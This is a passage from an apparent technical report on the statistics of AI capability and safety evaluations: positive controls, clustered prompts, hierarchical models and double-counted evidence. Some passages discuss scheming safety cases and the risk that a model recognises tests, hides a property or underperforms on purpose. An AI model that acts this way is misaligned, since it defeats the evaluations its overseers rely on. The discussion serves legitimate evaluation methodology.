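Positive controls can provide that evidence, because the tester already knows that they have the property. In the example of the good or poor test, detecting one control raises the probability that the test is good from 50% to 90%. A negative on the new model would then lower the probability of H from 90% to 62%. If the test detects two controls and misses none, the same negative lowers it from 90% to 50%. An assessor who still attributes the negative to a poor test has to explain why the test detected the controls.

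With more controls, the tester can estimate S directly. Suppose the test detects 12 of 20 independent controls. If all values of S were equally plausible beforehand, the distribution for S becomes Beta(13, 9), with a mean of 0.59 and a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.78. The interval is still wide, but it excludes the very low values that made repeating the test so uninformative. Ten negative results now lower a prior of 90% to about 1%, compared with 37% under Beta(2, 3).

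The tester needs many more controls before a single negative result is reassuring. For that result to lower the probability from 90% to below 10% with perfect specificity, the mean sensitivity must exceed 80/81. Starting from the same uniform distribution, the tester would need to run at least 80 controls and detect them all.

Even a perfect calibration might not reduce the 20% chance that the method is useless, because the new model might recognise a test that the controls did not. The tester would have to reduce that chance in other ways, such as by training some controls to hide the property.

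Testers also need to calibrate specificity, because it tends to fall as sensitivity rises. Singpurwalla, Arnold and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial and Amiable Inference in Medical Diagnosis, Reliability, and Survival Analysis*, call the two rates "adversarial" and use joint distributions that reflect this tendency. A tester who counts faint signs of a property as positive will catch more of the controls, but will also flag more models that lack the property. For one result on one model, the correlation makes no difference, since P(negative | H) depends only on sensitivity and P(negative | not-H) only on specificity. It matters when the tester has data on only one of the rates, because evidence of higher sensitivity is then mild evidence of lower specificity.

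A dispute from early in the coronavirus pandemic shows how much a small error in specificity can matter. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed a study that had tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the study's team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of people had been infected. In calibration, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 people known to be uninfected and positive for 103 of 122 known to have been infected.

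The estimated specificity is 99.5%, but with only 401 people in the calibration sample, it could easily be a little lower. At 98.5%, false positives alone would produce 50 positives among 3,330 uninfected people. When Gelman and Carpenter included this uncertainty, without adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the 95% interval for the infected share was 0 to 1.8%. An evaluator looking for a rare property in many models, or a rare behaviour in many responses, would face the same problem.

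### Clustered prompts

Calibration counts and clean results are both less informative if the trials resemble one another. Twenty runs on one control model are not twenty controls, and prompts written from one template are not independent prompts. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect. If n responses fall into clusters of m, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

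n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the design effect. When ρ is 0, every response counts in full, and when ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single response. In Kaur's example, clusters of 25 with ρ = 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so the 520 prompts in AdvBench would count as about 153 independent prompts.

Measured correlations can be far higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions on the same rule ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. The design effect was about 40, which reduced the effective sample to roughly 130 questions. For a model that scored 75%, the margin of error grew from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which was too wide to rank the three leading models. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of questions about one rule would provide only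 as much information as 1.1 independent questions.

Asking the same prompt repeatedly causes a similar loss of information. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither study tested for a dangerous property, and ρ for a safety test has to be estimated from that test's own data.

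The effective sample size is a good guide to the margin of error, but a poor one to the chance of a completely clean result. Kaur calls putting n_eff into the usual formula a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own rate of harm drawn from a Beta distribution. Suppose the average rate is 1 in 1,000, and the 520 prompts come in clusters of 25 with ρ = 0.1. The chance of a clean result is then:

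| Method | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| Treat all prompts as independent | 59% |
| Put n_eff = 153 into the independent formula | 86% |
| Beta-binomial model | 77% |

The beta-binomial model uses the same average as for repeated tests, with a cluster's unknown rate in place of the unknown sensitivity. It also weakens the update from a clean result. If the alternative is a model with half that rate of harm, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.77, so it lowers a prior of 50% to 47% instead of 44%.

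Other corrections work well for average scores but badly for clean results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) widens the standard error when scores on questions in the same cluster tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction. If the model never fails, no score deviates from the mean, so the standard error is zero. A bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data, has the same defect because every resample of clean results is also clean.

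When scores do vary, the bootstrap must follow the structure of the data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that resampling only individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty, because it ignores differences between scenarios and configurations. It proposes resampling scenarios first, then configurations, then runs.

An assessor can apply these corrections only if the developer reports how it grouped its trials. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Users receive individual responses, and an assessor can't calculate the rate of harm per response from these figures. In a preliminary review of nine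 developer disclosures, Kaur found none that reported how much the trials depended on one another.

### Estimating error rates without known cases

Testers who have no positive controls they trust may still have results from many models. But the results of one test can't separate how common a property is from how often the test errs, which statisticians call an identification problem. Suppose 30 of 100 models test positive. Perhaps 30 models have the property and the test is perfect. Perhaps 60 have it, and the test has perfect specificity but catches only half of them. Or perhaps none has it, and the test wrongly flags 30% of models. All three explanations fit the results equally well, and testing more models would not help to choose between them.

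Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how a second test and a second group can solve it. Their method is a form of latent-class analysis, so called because the true class of each case is hidden. Let p be the share of a group that has the property, and let Se and Sp be each test's sensitivity and specificity. The share that tests positive on both is

P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p)

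The other three combinations of results have similar equations. Once the group's size is fixed, the four equations provide three independent facts per group, or six for two groups. This matches the number of unknowns, which are two shares, two sensitivities and two specificities. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes another design that works, with three tests on a single group, which has seven facts and seven unknowns. In either case, the tester must also assume that the tests do better than chance. Otherwise, a solution with every label reversed fits just as well.

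Testing one group with two tests gives only three facts for estimating five unknowns. In 1995, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal proposed putting prior distributions on the unknown error rates in such cases. The calculation then always gives an answer, but the answer depends partly on the priors, however much data there is.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions behind Hui and Walter's method. The property must be more common in one group than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both groups, and the tests must be independent given whether the property is present. An AI tester might use older models as one group and recent models as the other. The first assumption would probably hold for a capability, but the second is doubtful because recent models may be better at recognising tests.

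The third is the most dangerous to get wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a property, and two tests both flag the same 20 of them and no others. Because the tests agree on every model, a latent-class analysis would conclude that 20 models have the property and that both tests are perfect, when each test's sensitivity is actually 40%. Statisticians have extended the method to allow for dependent tests, but each extension adds unknowns. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* cautions that the estimates always depend to some extent on the chosen model.

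The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about 5 percentage points took 50,000 samples, which is far more than the number of distinct AI models.

There are easily that many responses to judge, however, so latent-class methods are more promising for automated judges than for whole evaluations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies one to a language model that judges the same item repeatedly. It measures the correlation between repeated judgements separately for correct and incorrect responses. If these were pooled, an accurate judge's repeated judgements would be correlated merely because it usually accepts correct responses and rejects incorrect ones. The UK AI Security Institute's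 *LLM judges on trial* describes a related framework for assessing an automated judge's reliability while answering the main research question about the model.

### Hierarchical models

Evaluation results usually have several layers. A model makes repeated attempts at a task, the tasks belong to a benchmark, and several benchmarks cover one domain. A hierarchical model estimates all the layers at once. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework and software package of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. In its simplest form, the model has a success rate pⱼ in each domain j, and

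log[pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)] ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here μ is the average across domains on the log-odds scale and σ is how much the domains differ. The analyst puts prior distributions on μ and σ, then uses the data to update them along with every pⱼ. The estimate for a domain with few results also depends on results from the other domains, which pull it towards the average (partial pooling).

Luettgau and colleagues applied the hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated success rates of 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them tested reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was halfway between the two rates, with an interval wide enough to include both. If H were the claim that Claude's overall success rate is at least 75%, the simple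 average would count as a positive result and the hierarchical estimate would not. The assessor has to decide which average H refers to, because that can't be determined by a statistical model.

The framework also handles repeated attempts at hard tasks. The team ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed, so ten attempts provided little more information than one. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than one that used a single rate for all attempts.

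The output is a distribution for the model's true success rate, which gives the probability of H at any threshold. Luettgau and colleagues also use these distributions to compare two models, treating them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can mislead when a model has only a handful of results, because its interval is then very wide and might contain almost any other model's, even if their abilities differ.

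*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Stable estimates can still be too low if a model underperforms on every task.

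A hierarchical model can also combine positive controls, giving each control its own sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter did the equivalent with later data from the antibody study, covering 13 studies of specificity but only three of sensitivity. When they let sensitivity vary freely between studies, the 95% interval for the Santa Clara test's sensitivity ran from 0.065 to 1. The infected share could then be as high as 16%, although only 1.5% of people had tested positive. They had to assume that sensitivity varied little between studies, which narrowed the interval for sensitivity to 0.62 to 0.96 and the interval for the infected share to 0.1% to 2.1%.

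That assumption was reasonable for a blood test but is harder to defend for an AI evaluation, where one control model may show a property openly and another may conceal it. A developer who ran each of three control models a thousand times would know each model's detection rate almost exactly, but would still have only three rates from which to estimate how much detection varies between models.

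## How the same information gets counted twice

So far, the assessor has multiplied the prior odds by a likelihood ratio based on the test's error rates. This is safe only if the information behind the prior doesn't help predict the test's errors. But the trends, papers and expert opinions behind a prior often draw on the same benchmarks, models and methods as the evaluation. An assessor who ignores this overlap counts the shared information twice and usually ends up too confident.

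### The likelihood ratio to use after a prior

Let B be the background information that the assessor used to set the prior, and E the evaluation result. If H is true, the probability of both is

P(B and E | H) = P(B | H) × P(E | H, B)

The same equation holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other and multiplying by the original odds gives

posterior odds = odds of H given B × P(E | H, B) / P(E | not-H, B)

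The assessor therefore needs the probability of the result given that B is already known about the model. The stand-alone ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is a safe substitute only if B and E are conditionally independent, meaning that B doesn't help predict the result once the assessor knows whether H is true.

In the extreme case, B already includes E. Suppose a panel has lowered its estimate of H from 50% to 5% because of a negative on the invented Test B. The panel now knows the result, so the probability of the negative given B is 1 whether or not H is true. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate should stay at 5%. A company that took the panel's 5% as its prior and updated on the same negative again would wrongly get 0.3%.

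### A reassuring trend and a negative test

Partial overlap is more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor starts with a 50% probability for H and then gets two reassuring pieces of evidence: a trend forecast that puts the model below the threshold and a negative test. Each has a probability of 0.4 if H is true and 0.9 if H is false. The forecast lowers the probability of H to 31%. If the assessor then applies the test's stand-alone ratio of 0.4/0.9, the probability falls to 16%.

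But the forecast may come from earlier models' scores on the same tasks. A model with a reassuring forecast will then usually test negative whether or not it has the capability. Suppose that, once the trend is known, a negative result has a probability of 0.85 if H is true and 0.95 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is now 0.89 instead of 0.44, so the test lowers the probability of H to 28%, a drop of about two percentage points instead of fourteen.

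Counting models shows why 28% is correct. Of 1,000 such models, 500 have the capability, and 170 of those get both reassuring results. About 428 of the 500 that lack the capability also get both. That makes about 598 models with both results, of which 170, or 28%, have the capability. An assessor who multiplied the stand-alone ratios would expect only about 99 of the 598 to have it.

If the test's overall error rates stay the same, these figures also determine the answers for the other combinations of results:

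| Trend | Test | Treated as independent | Allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Negative | 16% | 28% |
| Reassuring | Positive | 73% | 57% |
| Worrying | Negative | 73% | 57% |
| Worrying | Positive | 97% | 91% |

Ignoring the overlap makes the assessor too confident in every row, but the overlap can strengthen a test result as well as weaken it. After a worrying trend, a negative result has a probability of 0.10 if H is true and 0.45 if H is false. Its ratio is therefore 0.22, which is stronger evidence against H than the stand-alone ratio of 0.44. An assessor who discounted every test result by a fixed amount would get this case wrong.

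### When agreement is harmless

Two sources can agree because both are usually right. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a capability, and two tests are both positive for 41 models, both negative for 41 and split on the other 18. Two very different pairs of tests could produce exactly these results:

| | Accurate, independent tests | Weaker, dependent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity of each test | 0.90 | 0.70 |
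| Probability of two positives if H is true | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Probability of two positives if H is false | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood ratio for two positives | 81 | 2.9 |
| Probability of H, from a prior of 50% | 99% | 74% |

In both cases, the correlation between the two tests across all the models is 0.64. The accurate tests agree because they are usually right, and an assessor can safely multiply their likelihood ratios. The weaker tests agree partly because they make the same mistakes. An assessor who sees only the results can't tell which pair of tests produced them.

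### What correlated benchmark scores can't show

Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single weighted combination of scores, called the first principal component, accounted for 79.4% of the variation among frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation.

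*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives an even higher figure, 90%, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that found 66% across 591 models. The figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The five did not include the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with those on the coding benchmark HumanEval. That correlation is uncertain too, because some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

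A second benchmark can add useful evidence even when its scores correlate strongly with the first's. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a simple model in which each score is a multiple of one general ability plus an error specific to that item. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with the ability, their scores correlate at 0.81 across models, even though their errors are independent. If H were about the ability itself, the second benchmark would provide a fresh check on the first.

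The statistical method affects what the percentages mean. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, latent-factor models allow for errors specific to each benchmark, while principal components include those errors in the estimate of capability. But a latent-factor model can't separate general ability from a distortion that affects all the benchmarks. If a developer trained its models on material that resembled many benchmarks, all the scores would rise together, and the general factor would include the increase.

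Errors that are independent at each level of ability can also become dependent when the assessor reduces ability to a yes-or-no claim. In the earlier example of network-intrusion tasks, the test missed 42% of capable models just above the threshold and 2% of those well above it, or 22% overall when the two groups were equally common. If two such tests were conditionally independent given H, both would miss a capable model 4.8% of the time. The correct figure is 8.8%, because a capable model that the first test misses is probably close to the threshold, where the second test is more likely to miss it too.

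To measure conditional dependence, testers need models whose true state they know. Suppose two tests each miss 8 of 20 models known to have the property. If the misses were independent, both tests should miss about three of the same models. If they both miss the same seven, they probably share a weakness. Testers also need models known to lack the property, to see whether the tests' false positives coincide. Studies of benchmark scores alone can't measure either kind of overlap.

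### Experts who have read the same results

Experts may have already seen the evaluation result when they give their estimates, especially if the developer has published it or circulated a draft. Recording their estimates before the test prevents this, but they may still rely on tests of the model's predecessor, which the assessor may have already included separately in the prior.

*Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information. In a simple case, two experts have each read ten studies, and six of the studies are on both lists. Together they have read 14 studies, but an assessor who treats their opinions as independent gives them the weight of 20 studies.

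*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists similar training and methods as further causes of agreement between experts. The correlations it cites range from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising from the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60.

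In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of the available evidence plus some random error. If one AI expert looks only at coding scores and another only at mathematics scores, and those scores have a correlation of 0.6, the experts' opinions also have a correlation of 0.6 before any random error. Random error lowers that correlation, so disagreement between experts may only reflect carelessness and doesn't prove that they have independent knowledge.

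How much is a panel of correlated experts worth? Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as informative as a group of dependent ones. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity with an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The average of their estimates has an error variance of

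σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This has the same form as the effective sample size for clustered prompts. Five sources with ρ = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, so extra sources soon add very little:

| Correlation between errors | 5 sources | 20 sources | Unlimited sources |
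|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler describe these upper limits as "remarkably low". The limits can have a large effect on the probability of H. Suppose five equally good experts estimate a model's time horizon, each with a standard error of one doubling, and their average is 10 hours. H is the hypothesis that the horizon is at least 20 hours. With no other information about the horizon, the probability of H is 1.3% if the experts' errors are independent but about 10% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

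The formula assumes that the sources' errors are jointly normal, that all the sources are equally accurate and that every pair of errors is equally correlated, so it would be only a rough guide for a panel in which two experts work together and three do not. It also applies to estimates of a quantity, such as a time horizon, so an assessor can't use it directly to combine yes-or-no test results.

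In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the experts' errors, but the figures for medicine, economics and sports are correlations between their opinions. Suppose the experts' errors are independent and vary as much as the true values do from case to case. Their opinions will then have a correlation of 0.5, only because they all partly track the truth. Putting 0.5 into the formula would count five of these experts as 1.7 independent ones, when they should count as five.

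The level of agreement matters when choosing a panel. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Hogarth for how well the average of a group of experts tracks the truth:

correlation of the average with the truth = √n × v / √[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here v is the average correlation between one expert's opinions and the truth, and r is the average correlation between two experts' opinions. With five experts, v = 0.50 and r = 0.50, the panel's average opinion would have a correlation of 0.65 with the truth. Five experts who were individually worse but agreed less (v = 0.45, r = 0.20) would reach 0.75. An assessor might therefore learn more by adding a network defender to a panel of machine-learning researchers than by adding another excellent researcher.

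### Trends and papers that use the same tests

An assessor who forecasts a model's time horizon from METR's trend and then measures it on METR's tasks uses the same human completion times in both steps. If those times are too long, the forecast and the measurement will both be too high, so a match between them is no evidence against this error.

Flawed scoring has a similar effect. The faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified can lower the scores of both earlier models and a new one, so a forecast below 90% and a measured score below 90% may have the same cause. If so, the new model's score would be much weaker evidence of limited programming ability than its agreement with the trend suggests.

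Published findings often come from running the same test on similar models. If poor prompts failed to elicit a capability that an earlier model had, they may also fail to elicit it in a new one. Ten papers that report results from one public benchmark on ten similar models are therefore closer to ten runs of a single test than to ten independent studies, and the later negative results add less evidence than the first.

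Sources can be wrong for the same reason even if they share no results. Academic researchers, company testers and outside experts, all working separately, may miss the same capability because nobody has yet found the right way to prompt the model.

### How the EU code links background information and tests

The EU code makes some dependence almost inevitable. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, Measure 3.2 requires model-independent information to inform the design of model evaluations. Measure 2.1 also has companies consider this information when deciding which risks to analyse, and Measure 3.4 has them use it again, with the test results, to estimate the risk. A single literature review can therefore influence which dangers a company considers, which tests it runs and how it interprets the results.

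This is mostly sensible, since a company that ignored the literature would probably test for the wrong things. But if the literature overlooks a method of attack, the company may both set its prior too low and leave that method out of its tests.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test catches 80% of capable models if its tasks cover the right method and none if they don't. The tasks cover the right method for 90% of all capable models, so the overall sensitivity is 72%. But if a model is capable even though the literature suggests it is safe, it is more likely to be capable in some way that researchers overlooked. If the tasks cover the right method for only half of those models, the sensitivity after a reassuring literature review is 40%. With a specificity of 95%, a negative result should then lower a prior of 30% to 21%, rather than to the 11% that the overall sensitivity would give.

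The link can also make a negative result more reassuring. If the literature identifies the most likely way for a model to carry out an attack, and the testers build difficult, realistic tasks around it, the test will miss fewer capable models. The assessor should then use a higher sensitivity than the test's average.

### Two claims that rest on one method

These problems have already appeared in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it lacked either the necessary stealth or sufficient situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.

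*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If, for illustration, each negative result had a likelihood ratio of 0.8, eleven independent negative results would lower a prior of 50% to 8%, but three would lower it only to 34%.

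The reviewers considered likelihood ratios but did not publish any, partly because the evidence was "overlapping and non-independent". They also thought the probabilities would be highly subjective, and that the main disputes were about what the tests measured and whether the results would carry over to actual use. Instead, they described the evidence as weak or moderate support for each claim. That avoids false precision, but readers cannot tell how much the overlap affected each rating.

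Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined what would happen if another company tried to reuse DeepMind's argument. They wrote a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. One weakness they listed was that the claims about stealth and situational awareness both rested on proxy evaluation, in which testers use tasks that stand in for the real danger. They rated this weakness high in severity and left it unresolved.

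The weakness is serious because the argument needs only one of the two claims to be true, so the second is meant to be a backup. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, both claims are wrong 1% of the time. But if a single flaw in the method has a 5% chance of making both claims wrong, and any other errors are independent, both are wrong about 5.3% of the time. Barrett and colleagues also list a possible flaw of this kind: a situationally aware model could recognise the tests and change its behaviour. It might then appear to lack both abilities.

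Because the trial was a paper exercise, the severity rating reflects the researchers' judgement, not a measured rate of joint failure. They plan to remove the part of the case inherited from DeepMind and rely on controls, such as monitoring the agent's code. But the argument for those controls depends on four properties being sufficient together, which requires that the four have no failure mode in common. Barrett and colleagues list this requirement as another unresolved, high-severity weakness.

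## Ways to combine sources that share information

To update correctly on a negative test after a reassuring trend, an assessor has to know how often models with that trend test negative. Often nobody has measured this, so the assessor has to trace, model or guess how much the two sources overlap. In the invented trend-and-test example, the prior is 50%, and the trend forecast and the negative result each have a likelihood ratio of 0.44 on their own. The correct combined ratio is 0.40, which gives a posterior of 28%, while multiplying the two ratios gives 0.20 and a posterior of 16%.

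### Tracing each item to its source

Provenance tracing means listing the tasks, scoring software, models and human data behind each piece of evidence, and the results each expert had read. Suppose an assessor has a trend forecast, two papers, two expert estimates and a new test. The list might show that the forecast and both papers rely on the same public benchmark. It might also show that one expert relied on those papers, while the other drew on years of defending networks. If the new test uses fresh tasks, the six pieces of evidence come from about three sources.

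The assessor can delete an exact copy, but most overlap is partial, and a second item from the same source usually adds something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much it adds for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. If the correctness of reports from the same source has a correlation of 0.3, a second agreeing report counts as 0.53 of an independent one and a third as 0.18. At a correlation of 0.6, they count as 0.24 and 0.03. Three agreeing reports therefore count as 1.7 independent reports in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Clemen and Winkler's formula for normally distributed errors would give 1.9 and 1.4, which is slightly too high here.

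Tracing depends on records that developers may not share. It also can't reveal a blind spot that left no record, such as a way of prompting the model that nobody has tried.

Before the test, the assessor should record the prior and two other probabilities: the chance of a negative result if the model is capable despite the reassuring trend, and the chance of one if it is not capable. In the example these are 0.85 and 0.95, a ratio of 0.89. An assessor who estimates them after seeing the result may be swayed by it.

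### Removing evidence that an expert has already used

If an expert's estimate already reflects a test result, the assessor can remove its effect by dividing the expert's odds by the result's likelihood ratio. Suppose an expert puts H at 20% after seeing a negative on Test A, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.63. Dividing the expert's odds of 0.25 by 0.63 gives 0.40, so the estimate before the test was about 28%. The assessor can start from 28% and apply the test once, or keep the 20% and leave the test out. Applying the result to the 20% would count the test twice and wrongly give 14%.

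The division works only with the ratio that the expert actually used. An expert who mistook Test A for the much more sensitive Test B would have used a ratio of 0.053, and so must have started at 83%. A correct update would have lowered that only to 75%. So it is worth asking experts what they believed before the test as well as what they believe now.

Two experts who have read some of the same studies need a similar correction:

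combined odds = odds of expert 1 × odds of expert 2 / odds given the shared information alone

In the earlier example, two experts each read ten studies, six of them the same. If both start at 50% and each study has an independent likelihood ratio of 0.8, each expert should arrive at about 10%. The six shared studies alone would justify 21%, and the formula gives a combined probability of 4%, which is correct for 14 distinct studies. Without dividing out the shared studies, the answer would be 1%. The hard part is working out what the shared studies would justify alone, since neither expert has been asked for that probability.

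Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* that combining opinions exactly generally requires the prior and likelihood behind each one, as well as any dependence between them. They count it as an advantage that people can combine probability distributions without knowing how each was produced, which is useful when the sources are different kinds of sensor. For someone assessing an AI, this is also a danger, because an expert's 20% looks the same whether or not it already accounts for the test result.

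### Modelling the shared cause

A Bayesian network is a probability model with a variable for each uncertain fact and links showing which facts directly influence which others. If two sources share a cause of error, the network includes that cause as a variable linked to both, so the calculation accounts for it.

In the trend-and-test example, the cause might be prompts that fail to elicit the capability, both from the earlier models behind the forecast and from the new one. Suppose there is a one in three chance of this flaw. If it is present, a capable model always gets a reassuring forecast and a negative test. If it is absent, each source wrongly clears a capable model 10% of the time, independently. The probability that both clear a capable model is then

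1/3 + 2/3 × 0.1² = 34%

The flaw makes no difference to models that lack the capability, and 85.5% of those get two reassuring results. These are the same figures as before, so the posterior is again 28%. But the network also shows what the assessor would gain by investigating the flaw:

| What the assessor knows about the flaw | Probability of H |
|---|---|
| One in three chance before the results | 28% |
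| It is present | 54% |
| It is absent | 1% |

The two reassuring results raise the probability of the flaw from 33% to 52%. An assessor who can check the prompts should probably do so before using them to collect more results.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) used a network to study how much a second line of argument adds to a safety case. The claim was that a software-based safety system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument relied on a long run of failure-free tests, and the other on a formal check that the system met its specification. However, the specification might be wrong, and so might the oracle, which testers use to judge whether the system responded correctly. If both were wrong, neither argument would be sound.

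In one calculation, Littlewood and Wright assumed 4,602 tests without a failure and a 20% chance that the specification was wrong. The remaining doubt about the claim was 0.022% if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, and 9.8%, about 450 times as high, if the oracle was always wrong in those cases. With another set of beliefs, each argument alone left a doubt of 12%. Together they left 4.5%, which is more than the 1.4% given by multiplying the two doubts.

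A second supportive argument could reduce confidence. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, the formal check alone raised confidence in the claim from 80% to 96.6%, and the tests alone raised it to 99.96%, but adding the check to the tests lowered it to 96.7%. They had assumed that any system would pass a check against a wrong specification, while few would pass against a correct one. Passing was therefore strong evidence that the specification was wrong, which cast doubt on the oracle and the tests. They thought some of these beliefs might be unrealistic, and left open whether real experts would hold similar ones. Someone assessing an AI model might reason the same way if it behaved perfectly in every test, since this could mean that the model recognises the tests.

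Even this simplified network had 12 adjustable parameters in the case Littlewood and Wright studied. They found its behaviour hard to understand and warned against naively trusting the numbers such networks produce. They also found no standard way to build the combined network from two separate ones, because linking the arguments requires judgements that neither network contains.

### Discounting the second source

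A simpler approach is to raise the second likelihood ratio to a power, a:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ᵃ

With a = 1 the second source counts in full, and with a = 0 it doesn't count at all. The idea resembles the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (2000) for using data from an earlier study when analyzing a new one. They raise the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1 before combining it with the initial prior.

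The choice of power can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the AIDS drug AZT in 183 patients, using data from an earlier trial of 823. When the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.02, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57, which includes zero (no effect). At an average weight of 0.53, it ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. They recommend trying several settings, some that give the earlier data little weight and some that give it a lot.

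In the trend-and-test example, the correct power is 0.14, because 0.44 raised to that power is 0.89. An assessor who chose 0.5 as a compromise would get 23% instead of 28%. The correct power also depends on the results:

| Trend | Test | Correct power | Posterior with a power of 0.14 | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Negative | 0.14 | 28% | 28% |
| Reassuring | Positive | 0.61 | 36% | 57% |
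| Worrying | Negative | 1.85 | 84% | 57% |
| Worrying | Positive | 0.27 | 88% | 91% |

After a worrying trend, a negative test deserves more weight than it would have alone, so no power between 0 and 1 is right.

Data provide little help in choosing the power. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) treated the power as unknown and tried to estimate it from two trials of the same drug, whose risk ratios were almost identical at 1.16 and 1.17. The researchers started with a uniform distribution for the power, and the data hardly changed it. Even with perfect agreement and unlimited new data, the distribution's mean would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6, because two datasets provide only two observations of how much datasets differ, however many patients are in each. One alternative Pawel and colleagues suggest is to fix the power using outside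 knowledge of how similar the studies are.

*ANPP* (2024) explains that other methods choose the power according to how well the old and new data agree. This makes sense when the earlier study may have measured something different. It would be a mistake for sources that share information, since their agreement may come only from shared errors, and the method would then give the most weight to the evidence that should be discounted most.

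### Pooling when the dependence is unknown

If the assessor can't estimate the dependence at all, logarithmic pooling is a cautious option. The assessor updates the prior on each source separately, then takes a weighted geometric mean of the resulting odds, with weights that add up to one:

pooled odds = odds₁ʷ × odds₂¹⁻ʷ

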